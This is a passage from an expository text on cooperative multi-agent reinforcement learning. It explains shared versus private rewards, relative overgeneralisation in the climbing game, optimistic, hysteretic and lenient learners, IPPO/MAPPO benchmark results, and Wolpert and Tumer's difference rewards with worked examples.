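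In this example the reward signal is correct, because passing is better at the players' current skill levels. More trials would make the weaker player more certain of this, and an exact measure of that player's contribution would also favor passing over shooting. The team has reached a local optimum, and leaving it would mean accepting worse results for a while. Better credit assignment can help an agent learn something useful before its partner takes over, but it doesn't automatically make later practice worthwhile.

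Agents that learn separately can also respond to what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards, like the one that encouraged an agent to walk away from an item in the earlier grid example. As the number of agents grows, each agent's actions affect a smaller share of the rewards.

One remedy is to give all the agents the same policy, so that whatever one learns, the others learn too. An agent then cannot stay idle in a situation where its teammate would act. Sunehag and colleagues found that this worked well alongside their main method, value factorisation, which learns to split the team's value among the agents. Laziness also occurs in teams of language models, where a single model often fills every role.

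### What makes a shared reward easier to learn from

Designers can reduce the noise by averaging over more trials before each update. But to keep the error steady, they have to increase the number of trials in proportion to the number of agents. This may be practical in a fast simulator, but not for traffic lights, where each trial takes a day.

Sharing one policy among the agents can reduce the number of trials needed far more. Suppose that 100 agents in the earlier counting example share a policy and all have the same useful action. On average, 50 of them choose it. If 55 choose it in one trial, G is above average and the update strengthens the useful action, because most agents chose it. If 45 choose it, G is below average and the update weakens the other action, because most agents chose that one. Every trial therefore pushes the shared policy in the right direction, except for an exact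 tie, which has no effect. About eight trials are enough for the average push to equal two standard errors, however large the team is.

This saving disappears if the right action is different for each agent, as in Bagnell and Ng's construction. A shared policy can also prevent useful specialisation. Two survey robots with the same policy and the same observations cannot reliably go to different sites unless something distinguishes them. Sunehag and colleagues added each agent's role to its observations so that agents with the same policy could behave differently.

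The problem is also smaller when each agent affects only a few others. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks in which an agent's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours. A radio user, for instance, may compete only with users of the same access points. An agent's effect on distant parts of such a network shrinks exponentially with the number of links in between, so each agent can ignore everything beyond a chosen distance with only a small error. The difficulty then depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood rather than the size of the whole network, but the method works only if the local rewards that make up G can be observed.

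### How far shared rewards scale in practice

Without such help, the difficulties can appear in quite small teams. Yang and Liu trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers, using two standard policy-gradient methods, MAPPO and IPPO. MAPPO estimates the value of the whole team's situation during training, while each IPPO agent makes its own local estimate. They compared both with a method that adds guidance from a mathematical model of an efficient system. Scores closer to zero are better.

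| Agents | With guidance | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

With two agents, MAPPO, IPPO and the guided method performed about equally well. In larger teams, MAPPO and IPPO fell behind despite training for two and a half times as many episodes, and at the largest scales they failed to converge. The guided method worked with up to 1,500 agents because its model indicates whether each agent's action moves the system towards an efficient state, which a shared score does not. Designers need such a model to use the method.

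*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti et al., 2026) reports a similar limit in grid worlds where agents have to reach a set of targets. MAPPO failed with eight agents even after two billion interactions with the environment. The paper's method scaled to 128 agents. It trains one agent to reach any target, then uses a separate calculation to assign targets to the whole group.

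Noisy credit may not be the main cause of MAPPO's failure there. Pezzetti and colleagues emphasise that the number of joint situations and actions grows exponentially with the team, which would make learning hard even if each agent knew its contribution. Their method avoids both problems, but it relies on agents barely affecting one another's movements, so it would not suit a task in which two robots have to lift something together.

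The clearest recent case of a shared reward working well comes from language models. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a private number and asked the team to return all four in order. The agents were copies of one small model and shared a single policy. For each problem, the researchers had the team make eight separate attempts and compared the scores. They then reinforced everything the agents had written in the better attempts, without trying to work out who had contributed what.

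Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer, success fell to 13%, because sending a number helped only the other agents and many stopped doing it. On this task, an aligned reward mattered more than a precise one. The conditions favoured the shared reward, since the team had only four agents, they all needed the same behaviour, and the instructions included example messages, so the agents did not start from random actions.

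Jha and colleagues then tested the same policies in larger teams without retraining them. Policies trained with the shared reward still did best with up to 12 agents, but every method did poorly with 16, partly because the task gets harder. If every agent sends its number to all the others, 4 agents have to handle 12 deliveries and 16 agents have to handle 240. The researchers trained only teams of four, so the experiment doesn't show how well a shared reward would work for training 16 agents from the start.

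## Why do agents that learn at the same time mislead one another?

Large teams learn slowly from a shared reward because the other agents' choices obscure each agent's own effect, and more trials reduce that problem. But even two agents whose shared reward has no randomness can settle on the wrong actions, however many trials they have. Each agent judges an action by the results it brought, which depended on what its partner was doing at the time. While both agents are still experimenting, an action that would be best if the partner chose the matching one may look terrible.

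### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows this with a small example called the climbing game. Two agents each choose X, Y or Z, and both receive the reward in the table, which is also G.

| | Agent 2 chooses X | Agent 2 chooses Y | Agent 2 chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses X | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses Y | −30 | 7 | 6 |
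| Agent 1 chooses Z | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (X, X), but the agents don't know the table. Each one uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value. After every trial, the agent moves its estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards the reward it received. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another, but less often as training goes on.

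At first both agents choose almost at random. When agent 1 tries X, it gets 11, −30 and 0 about equally often, an average of −6.3. Y averages −5.7 and Z averages 1.7. Agent 2's averages for X, Y and Z are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore come to prefer Z, a joint action worth 5.

They then improve one step at a time. With agent 2 at Z, agent 1 finds that Y gives a reward of 6 instead of 5 and switches. With agent 1 at Y, agent 2 finds that Y gives 7 instead of 6 and switches too. They stop there because (Y, Y) is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent then tries X alone, the reward drops from 7 to −30, so each trial makes X look like a bad choice. Claus and Boutilier's agents followed this path and never reached the reward of 11.

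Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The agents prefer an action that does passably with many partner actions to one that does best with the right partner action. If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between Y and Z, X is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 chooses X more than 61% of the time. Agent 2 has much the same reason to avoid X until agent 1 chooses it, so neither agent starts choosing X.

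Large penalties make the problem worse, but it can occur without them. Wei and Luke (2016) give an example in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*. Two agents get a reward of 10 if both choose the first of three actions and nothing if only one does. Any combination of the other two actions gives between 5 and 7. When the partner chooses at random, the three actions average 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so the agents tend to settle on the combination that gives 7 instead of the one that gives 10.

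Exact credit would not have solved the agents' problem in the climbing game. While agent 2 is choosing Y, agent 1's switch to X lowers G from 7 to −30, so agent 1 would be discouraged from switching even if its credit came from a perfect counterfactual. Like the weaker football player who stops shooting, agent 1 has correct information about its partner's present behaviour but needs to know what would happen if they both changed.

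### Ties and outdated experience

Agents can also fail because several joint actions are equally good and the agents don't agree on one. The two survey robots have this problem under the team reward, since (A, B) and (B, A) both bring 14. If each robot knows only that both sites belong to some best plan and picks one by tossing a coin, they go to different sites half the time. With five robots and five sites that each need one visitor, random choices cover every site less than 4% of the time.

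This problem, often called miscoordination, is usually easier to escape. If both robots start by going to A, either can raise G by moving alone, and the main risk is that both move at once. Small chance differences between learners often break the tie. In a game with two matching choices worth 10 each, Claus and Boutilier's agents soon settled on one or the other, each in about half the runs.

A third problem is that old experience goes out of date when a partner changes its behaviour. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent can treat its partners as part of the environment only while their behaviour stays fixed. Once they learn too, the environment keeps changing (non-stationarity), and the usual guarantees for a single learner no longer apply.

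Suppose agent 2 in the climbing game tried Y 100 times while agent 1 played Z, and got 0 each time. Agent 1 then switches to Y, so agent 2 would now get 7 from Y and 6 from Z. If agent 2 weights all its past rewards equally, it needs more than 600 new trials of Y before its estimate for Y rises above 6. If it instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, it needs only 19 trials.

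But an agent that forgets quickly also overreacts to accidents. Suppose the agents have reached (X, X) and agent 1 correctly values X at 11. If agent 2 tries Y once, the same learning rule cuts agent 1's estimate to 6.9, and two more tries in a row would push it below zero. Agent 1 may then abandon the best action because its partner was experimenting.

Such accidents become more common as the team grows. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the chance that at least one of n agents is exploring as 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the chance that each agent explores. If every agent explores 10% of the time, the chance is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

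Reducing exploration over time helps, but the pace matters. In a game with two best joint actions and a penalty of −100 for mixing them, Matignon and colleagues found that plain Q-learning succeeded between 0% and 97% of the time, depending on how quickly exploration faded. If it fades too early, the agents settle before they have found a best joint action.

### Learners that discount bad results

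One remedy is for each agent to assume that a bad result was its partner's fault. An optimistic learner raises its estimate when an action does better than expected and never lowers it. Its estimate for each action therefore becomes the best reward the action has ever brought. In the climbing game, its estimate for X becomes 11, so both agents choose X.

Optimism alone makes ties harder to resolve, because agents ignore the penalty for failing to match. In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller therefore added a second rule to their optimistic method, under which an agent keeps its current choice until it finds a strictly better one. Matignon and colleagues explain that Lauer and Riedmiller's method provably finds the best joint policy if the environment has no randomness.

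With random rewards, the same optimism misleads the agents. Suppose (Y, Y) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7. Eventually both agents receive 14, and from then on they value Y at 14 and X at 11. They settle on (Y, Y) and never correct the mistake, because the zeros don't lower their estimates.

A hysteretic learner is less extreme. It lowers its estimates after bad results, but more slowly than it raises them after good ones. The table shows agent 1's estimates when agent 2 chooses at random. The hysteretic learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards a better result and a hundredth of the way towards a worse one.

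| Action | Plain average | Hysteretic | Optimistic | Hysteretic, if (Y, Y) pays 14 or 0 | Optimistic, if (Y, Y) pays 14 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −6.3 | 6.7 | 11 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Y | −5.7 | 4.8 | 7 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Z | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5 | 4.2 | 5 |

The hysteretic estimates are the levels at which upward and downward adjustments balance. When the estimate for X is 6.7, a reward of 11 raises it by 0.43, while rewards of −30 and 0 together lower it by 0.43. X ranks first in both versions, but when the reward for (Y, Y) is random, its lead over Y shrinks from 1.9 to 0.6, which chance can easily overturn.

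A lenient learner ignores most bad results from an action at first, then takes more of them into account each time it uses the action. This suits a team whose members all start learning together, because early failures are mostly due to partners' inexperience, while later ones are more likely to reflect the action itself. The lenient learner is close to using a plain average by the time random rewards would mislead an optimistic learner.

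Wei and Luke compared these methods over 10,000 runs of each of three versions of the climbing game. In the partly random version, one joint action has a random reward. In the fully random version, every joint action has a random reward, but its average is the same as in the original game. The table shows how often the agents found (X, X).

| Learner | Fixed rewards | Partly random | Fully random |
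|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Matignon and colleagues had found a similar pattern with different settings. Their optimistic learners fell from 100% with fixed rewards to 7% in the partly random version. Their hysteretic learners fell from 100% with fixed rewards to 82% in the partly random version and 0% in the fully random one. In a game with several steps, optimistic learners reached the best outcome in every trial when one of the rewards was always 7, but never reached it when that reward was replaced with an equal chance of 14 or 0.

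The lenient learner's high scores depended partly on tuning. With fixed rewards, Wei and Luke's settings made an agent ignore most bad results until it had used an action about 3,900 times. In the fully random version, they set this threshold at about 1,200 uses. A designer who doesn't know how random the rewards are would have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

More agents make it harder to tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. Matignon and colleagues also tested a larger game with random rewards, in which at least half the agents had to choose a particular action to earn the best reward. Plain Q-learning succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents but 6% with four. The total number of agents matters less if only a few affect one another at a time. In a simulated surface of 270 small actuators that pushed an object, no more than 16 had to coordinate at once. Plain Q-learning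 greatly shortened the route to the goal there.

### Taking turns and training together

If only one agent learns at a time, its partner's behaviour stays fixed, so its evidence stays current. This removes non-stationarity, but it doesn't solve the climbing game. Suppose agent 1 learns first while agent 2 chooses at random. Agent 1 settles on Z because Z has the best average reward. Agent 2 then learns that Z is the best reply to Z. On later turns, their reward rises to 6 and then to 7, where it stays. They reach 11 only if the agent that stays fixed at the start happens to be choosing X.

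The agents could instead explore at the same moments and keep their behaviour fixed the rest of the time, which Matignon and colleagues mention as a way to stop one agent's exploration from disturbing another's learning. In the climbing game, one in nine random joint trials would then be (X, X), but an agent that averaged those trials would still value X at −6.3. The agents would also have to compare whole joint trials and keep the best one, which works if they have a common signal for when to explore and the rewards are not too random.

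Claus and Boutilier tested agents that observed their partner's choices and learned a separate value for every joint action, but these agents did little better than agents that saw only their own actions. They had learned a value of 11 for (X, X), but to judge an action they still weighted its joint values by how often their partner had made each choice, and their partner hardly ever chose X.

The agents had to choose actions differently to benefit from this information. Claus and Boutilier let them favour actions with a high best-case value, while accounting for how likely the partner was to make the matching choice. In a game with two best joint actions worth 10 and a safe one worth 2, these agents reached one of the best joint actions every time. Agents that considered only the best case did poorly because they could not agree on which of the two to aim for.

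A central trainer can also find the best joint action and tell each agent its part. It can settle ties, for instance by sending Robot 1 to site A. But the number of joint actions it has to evaluate soon becomes unmanageable as the team grows.

Many current methods therefore use central information only during training. MAPPO, for example, uses it to train its critic, which estimates the value of the team's situation but doesn't compare joint actions. The climbing game has only one situation, so MAPPO's critic, which uses information from all agents, would give the same estimate as IPPO's, which uses only one agent's observations. The two methods would be identical in this game, and both would start by drifting towards Z.

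### Why simple learners did so well

Despite these problems, independent learners can match or beat more elaborate methods on some difficult tasks, which researchers had not expected. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent learners called IPPO agents on a benchmark where each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent and the whole team shares a reward. The IPPO agents matched or beat methods that used central information on several hard maps. On the "corridor" map, IPPO won 80% of its games, while the published MAPPO result was 0%.

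PPO, the method behind both IPPO and MAPPO, uses clipping to limit how much a policy benefits from changing an action's probability in one update. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that clipping helps because it makes each agent's partners change less abruptly. IPPO performed poorly without clipping on all six maps where they tested this, and a lower learning rate did not give the same benefit. These results do not establish that steadier partners were the reason clipping helped.

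When Yu, Velu and colleagues tuned both methods carefully in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), the large gap with MAPPO nearly disappeared on most StarCraft maps. They also compared both methods with QMIX, a more elaborate method based on value factorisation. The table gives win rates on four of the harder maps.

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
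| corridor | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84% | 88% | 9% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 70% | 94% | 39% |

MAPPO went from 0% to 100% on "corridor" while its basic idea stayed the same, so implementation details can matter more than the differences between methods. MAPPO's clearest lead over IPPO was on the last map, where 27 agents fight 30 enemies.

Central information also helped in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 out of a possible 25 and MAPPO averaged 23.9, but with five players IPPO fell to 20.8 while MAPPO averaged 23.0. A Hanabi player has to infer what its partners know from the hints they give, so a critic that sees all the cards has much more information than one limited to a single player's view.

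Despite these successes, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO was still prone to relative overgeneralisation in a Stag Hunt, a task that penalises an agent for attempting a joint capture alone. They suggested that agents avoid the problem in StarCraft because a battle has many steps, which lets them reach a difficult joint manoeuvre through a series of easier ones. Two units can gradually learn to attack together, whereas players in the climbing game have to switch to X in the same trial.

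The comparisons can also hide differences in how many trials the methods need. PPO methods learn from recent trials and then discard them, while methods such as QMIX store and reuse old ones. Discarding old trials limits how much outdated partner behaviour an agent learns from, but it means more trials are needed. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, and gave the methods that discard trials ten times as many as the others. They considered this fair because trials are easy to produce in a fast simulator, which would not be true of physical robots.

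### Results from 2025 and 2026

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the StarCraft results carry over to tasks with no opposing team, such as moving a heavy box that two agents must push at the same time. Many methods that had led on StarCraft and simulated football did worse than standard ones on these tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that beating a scripted opponent takes different skills from exploring together and acting at the same moment. Researchers who tune their methods mainly on battles may therefore be improving skills that teams don't need for other tasks.

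The advantage of a central critic also varies from task to task. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, IPPO and MAPPO both did well in most scenarios, but IPPO outperformed MAPPO in three. By contrast, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept a higher long-term reward in a board game that mixes cooperation and competition. A critic with more information can give better estimates, but it must also learn to ignore more irrelevant detail.

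IPPO remains a common starting point. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses it as the main baseline for teams whose members have different abilities. However, IPPO agents that learn together can adapt to one another's habits, so an action that worked well with a familiar partner may fail with a new one.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents with IPPO on a wide range of tasks to try to reduce this dependence. The agents practised only with copies of themselves but learned to cooperate with partners they had never met. The results suggest that varying the task may prepare agents for new partners better than varying the partners on a single task. An agent that faces many tasks cannot rely on one memorised routine, so it is more likely to learn actions that still work when its partner behaves differently.

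## What makes a private reward both aligned and learnable?

The team reward G is aligned, but agents in a large team have trouble learning from it. They can learn easily from local rewards, which may be misaligned. To avoid both problems, Wolpert and Tumer subtracted from G a term that the agent's own action cannot change.

### Two definitions

In symbols, the earlier condition for alignment is that, for any two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in what agent i does, agent i's private reward g_i satisfies

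sgn[g_i(a) − g_i(a′)] = sgn[G(a) − G(a′)]

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Only the direction of change matters, so a designer can multiply an aligned reward by any positive number without spoiling it. Wolpert and Tumer proved that a reward is aligned exactly when it is a function of G and the other agents' actions that always rises with G. This leaves a designer many options besides the team reward.

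If every agent's reward is aligned, a Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent can raise G by changing only its own action. Two agents might still raise G by changing their actions together, as at (Y, Y) in the climbing game.

Learnability compares an agent's influence on its own reward with everyone else's influence on it:

learnability = average |g_i(a′_i, a_-i) − g_i(a_i, a_-i)| / average |g_i(a_i, a′_-i) − g_i(a_i, a_-i)|

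The learnability of agent i's private reward is a ratio. The numerator is the average change in the reward when agent i switches to an alternative action. The denominator is the average change when all the other agents switch actions and agent i keeps its own. In later work, Wolpert and Tumer inverted the ratio and called it opacity.

In the earlier counting example, where each agent adds either 1 or nothing to G, this ratio falls under the team reward as the team grows. Replacing one agent's action with another random choice changes G by 0.5 on average. Replacing everyone else's actions changes it by 0.5 in a team of two, 1.7 in a team of ten and 5.6 in a team of a hundred. The learnability of G is therefore 1, 0.30 and 0.09 respectively. Learnability is useful mainly for comparing two possible rewards for the same agent.

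### What has to go right

Good private rewards are only part of what a team needs. Wolpert and Tumer describe the rest with their "central equation", which starts from a score for each agent that they call its "intelligence". This score is the fraction of the agent's possible actions that would have done no better than the one it took, given what the others did. An agent scores 1 if no other action would have done better.

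Each agent has one score measured by its private reward and another measured by G. If N_g is the list of all the agents' scores by their private rewards, N_G is the list of their scores by G, and s is the designer's choice of rewards, then

P(G | s) = ∫ P(G | N_G, s) [ ∫ P(N_G | N_g, s) P(N_g | s) dN_g ] dN_G

The equation breaks the chance of reaching a given value of G into three factors.

| Factor | What it describes | What improves it |
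|---|---|---|
| P(N_g given s) | How well the agents do by their own rewards | Learnable rewards |
| P(N_G given N_g and s) | Whether agents that do well by their own rewards also do well by G | Aligned rewards |
| P(G given N_G and s) | How high G is when each agent does well by G, given the others' actions | Search that escapes poor local optima |

The two survey robots' rewards are misaligned with G when each robot is rewarded with the value of its site. At (A, A), each robot scores 1 by its own reward, because A always gives a higher reward than B. It scores only 0.5 by G, because moving to B would have increased G. The agents at (Y, Y) in the climbing game score 1 by both measures, and their only problem is the one shown in the last row of the table.

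Wolpert and Tumer designed their rewards to improve learnability and alignment, and left the search for better optima to other techniques. One is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a poor optimum. A designer can combine such techniques with better private rewards.

### Why no reward is perfect on both counts

A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the agent's own action. For a survey robot, such a reward would rank sites A and B in the same order every day. But G is higher when the robot and its partner are at different sites, so a reward that ignores the partner can't be aligned with G both when the partner is at A and when it is at B.

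Wolpert and Tumer give a similar example with numbers. One agent chooses x, another chooses y, and G is x times y. Raising x raises G if y is positive and lowers it if y is negative, so a reward based on x alone must sometimes favor a change in x that lowers G.

Alignment and learnability don't conflict if the other agents never affect which of an agent's actions is better, as when the robots survey separate valleys. Otherwise, an aligned reward has to depend partly on what the other agents do, which makes it noisier. If a designer has to compromise, Wolpert and Tumer recommend putting more weight on alignment as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that they don't settle into one that is bad for the global objective.

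### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

A difference reward has the form

D_i(a) = G(a) − h(a_-i)

where h may depend on the other agents' actions but not on agent i's. Every reward of this form is aligned. If agent i changes its action from a_i to a′_i and the others stay as they are, h has the same value before and after, so

D_i(a_i, a_-i) − D_i(a′_i, a_-i) = G(a_i, a_-i) − G(a′_i, a_-i).

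When an agent changes its action, its private reward and the global objective change by the same amount, so the designer can choose h purely to make the reward easier to learn from.

The baseline of 10.5 in the earlier policy-gradient example is a constant, the simplest kind of h, so it could not cancel the effect of Robot 2's choices. A better h rises and falls with the other agents' contributions, so subtracting it removes them from the reward.

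The proof also shows that a difference reward has the same Nash equilibria as the team reward, because it gives every agent the same incentives to change its action. A difference reward therefore cannot lead the agents in the climbing game away from (Y, Y).

### The wonderful life utility

One way to choose h is to ask what G would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action, c_i, while the others did what they did:

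WLU_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)

Wolpert and Tumer call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The default is often the agent's absence, so the reward measures what its presence added.

The table applies this to the two robots.

| Robot 1, Robot 2 | G | G without Robot 1 | Robot 1's reward | G without Robot 2 | Robot 2's reward |
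|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 14 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| B, A | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| A, A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

At (A, A) each robot earns 0, because its partner would have collected the same data anyway. Either could earn 4 by moving to B, so one of them moves and G rises to 14. Neither robot then gains by switching sites, because joining its partner would earn it 0. The two rewards at (A, A) add up to 0 while G is 10, but alignment doesn't require rewards to add up to G.

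In the counting example, the difference reward removes all the noise from other agents. G is the sum of everyone's contributions, so subtracting G without agent i leaves only agent i's contribution, which is exactly 1 or 0. With 100 agents, each agent needs only one trial of each action, compared with 198 under the team reward.

Drivers on the Braess network affect one another, so the noise doesn't vanish, but it becomes very small. When all 4,000 use the link, each one takes 80 minutes and adds about 80 minutes to the others' journeys, so the charge is 160. A driver who goes back to an old route takes 85 minutes and adds about 40 for the others, so the charge is 125. This saving of 35 minutes is easy to detect, because if a different driver goes back first, the charge for using the link changes by only 0.02 minutes. The total for all drivers changes by 35 minutes in that case.

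### The aristocrat utility

Instead of a single default, h can be the average result over everything the agent might have done:

AU_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − Σ_b p_i(b) · G(b, a_-i)

Here p_i(b) is the probability that agent i takes action b. Wolpert and Tumer call this the aristocrat utility. It is positive when the agent's action was better than its average action and negative when it was worse. They showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, no other difference reward has lower opacity. Kuba and colleagues' later method for limiting gradient noise uses the same kind of subtraction, and researchers now use a sequential version to train teams of language models.

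The weakness of aristocrat utility is that its average depends on the agent's own behaviour. As the agent learns, its action probabilities change, so the reward it was given no longer matches the aristocrat utility for its current behaviour. If the designer keeps updating the average, the same action with the same result earns a different reward later.

For example, suppose three actions would give G values of 0, 10 and 11 if the other agents' actions stayed the same. If an agent chooses at random, its average G is 7, so the second-best action gets a reward of 3 and the best gets 4. Once the agent takes the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the average is 10.4 and the best action's reward is only 0.6. An agent that still estimates the second-best action's reward at 3 may switch back to it.

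As a compromise, Wolpert and Tumer kept the default fixed but set it close to the agent's average action, even if no agent could take that action. For example, an agent that must choose one night of the week could have a default of one-seventh of a visit on each night. This reward function stays the same as the agent learns, and it approximates the aristocrat utility when G changes smoothly.

### How the default affects learning

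The robot example shows how much the default matters. The table gives Robot 1's reward for three choices of h. The last row gives how many times Robot 1 must try each site before the difference between its average rewards equals two standard errors, if Robot 2 chooses at random.

| Robot 1, Robot 2 | Team reward | Default is absence | Default is site A | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
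| A, A | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B, A | 14 | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| A, B | 14 | 10 | 0 | +5 |
| B, B | 4 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Trials needed | 13 | 13 | 22 | 11 |

In every column, Robot 1 gains 4 points by moving from A to B when its partner is at A and loses 10 when its partner is at B, so all the rewards are equally aligned. But with site A as the default, the robot needs more trials than with the plain team reward, so subtracting a counterfactual doesn't automatically make learning easier. The average does best, but only slightly.

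The benefit of subtraction appears when the team grows. Suppose 100 such pairs of robots work in separate valleys and G adds up all their results. Under the team reward, Robot 1 now needs about 1,500 trials of each site, because the results of the other 99 pairs also vary. Under the three difference rewards, it still needs 13, 22 and 11 trials, because the other pairs' results appear both in G and in the subtracted term, so they cancel.

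### Choosing a night at the bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur devised the El Farol problem, about a bar that people enjoy only if it is not too crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer used a harder version to compare rewards in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Every week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, so there were four times as many agents as the bar could comfortably hold over the week.

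G is highest, at about 13.2, when six visitors come on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all come on the seventh, which is so crowded that it adds almost nothing to G. Spreading everyone evenly across the seven nights gives a G of 3.1.

If the designer divides each night's value among its visitors, an agent in the crowd gets almost nothing and could get 0.31 by switching to one of the good nights. The switch would lower G by 0.03, because that night would become slightly too full. Under the wonderful life utility, with staying at home as the default, the agent would receive −0.03 for switching, so it would have no reason to switch.

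Wolpert and colleagues ran each reward 50 times. The divided reward gave poor results that got worse as the agents learned. The team reward and the difference reward both reached the best arrangement, but the team reward was much slower. It took 6,500 weeks when all seven nights counted, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward, and 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, between four and five times as long. The team reward worked well with few agents and got worse as the team grew, while the difference reward was much less affected.

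Wolpert and Tumer calculated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward in this problem, but their formula gives about 23 for 168 agents. Neither figure can be used to predict how much faster the agents learn, which also depends on how they explore and how many nights count.

In this experiment, all the agents used the same learning settings, which might have suited one reward better than another. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer addressed this by adjusting how randomly the agents explored and reporting the best result for each reward. They also compared three defaults for the wonderful life utility, using 60 agents that each attended between one and six nights a week.

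| Default | Results | What an agent has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | Good, but slightly worse as agents attended more nights | Attendance on its own nights |
| Attend every night | Poor when agents attended few nights, good when they attended six | Attendance on the other nights too |
| Attend an average amount each night | Best or equal best throughout | Attendance on all seven nights |

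The second default caught up because an agent that attends six nights out of seven comes close to attending every night. The average default was also the least sensitive to how randomly the agents explored. The team reward did poorly throughout and fell further behind as the agents attended more nights. The average default needs more communication than the default of staying at home, so a reward that is easier to learn from can be harder to compute.

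### Routing data and choosing among faulty devices

Routers that send their own data by the quickest path ignore the delay they cause to other traffic, just as the drivers did. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank compared this shortest-path rule with a difference reward on two small simulated networks, each with a bottleneck. Agents that handled data for the same destination shared one reward.

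The table shows the average delay over 50 runs. Routers in the first two columns had data on the recent load on every router. Those in the last column learned only from local observations and chose at random between the path they had learned and the shortest path.

| Network and traffic | Shortest path, full knowledge | Difference reward, full knowledge | Difference reward, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
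| A, light | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| A, heavy | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| B, light | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| B, medium | 4.37 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| B, heavy | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.82 |

With full knowledge, the difference reward cut delays by 9% to 15%. The learned version cut them by 2% to 6%, even though its routers had less information than the shortest-path routers. In larger tests, *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) found that the per-packet cost of shortest-path routing could be up to 32% higher. The learning routers almost always avoided Braess' paradox, in which an extra link slows everyone down.

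These experiments compared an aligned reward with a selfish one, so they show the value of alignment but not whether the routers would have learned more slowly from a team reward.

A problem about faulty measuring devices tests learnability more directly. Each device reads too high or too low by a fixed amount, and the aim is to choose a set of devices whose errors cancel in the average reading. A device that reads 2 units too high helps when paired with one that reads 2 units too low, but hurts when paired with another that reads high. In Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, each device had an agent that decided whether to include it.

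Tumer and Wolpert first tried 100 devices, with 200 rounds of choices in each of 1,000 runs. The aristocrat utility gave the smallest error. Agents with the team reward struggled to learn and did worse than a simple search that generated new sets of devices and kept the best so far. The aristocrat utility's advantage over that search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of up to 20 with 1,000 devices.

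More devices offer more ways for errors to cancel, so even random choices improve as the collection grows. Only the agents with the aristocrat utility improved faster than random choices did. Agents with the wonderful life utility did not, although that utility was just as well aligned. In this problem, the choice of h determined whether the agents gained more from extra devices than random choices did.

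### Aircraft and rovers

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) tested difference rewards in FACET, NASA's simulator of United States airspace. Each agent was responsible for a fix, a point on the map that aircraft pass through, rather than for one of the more than 40,000 daily flights. The agent chose how many miles apart approaching aircraft had to stay. A larger gap reduces crowding further along the route but delays aircraft that have not yet reached the fix.

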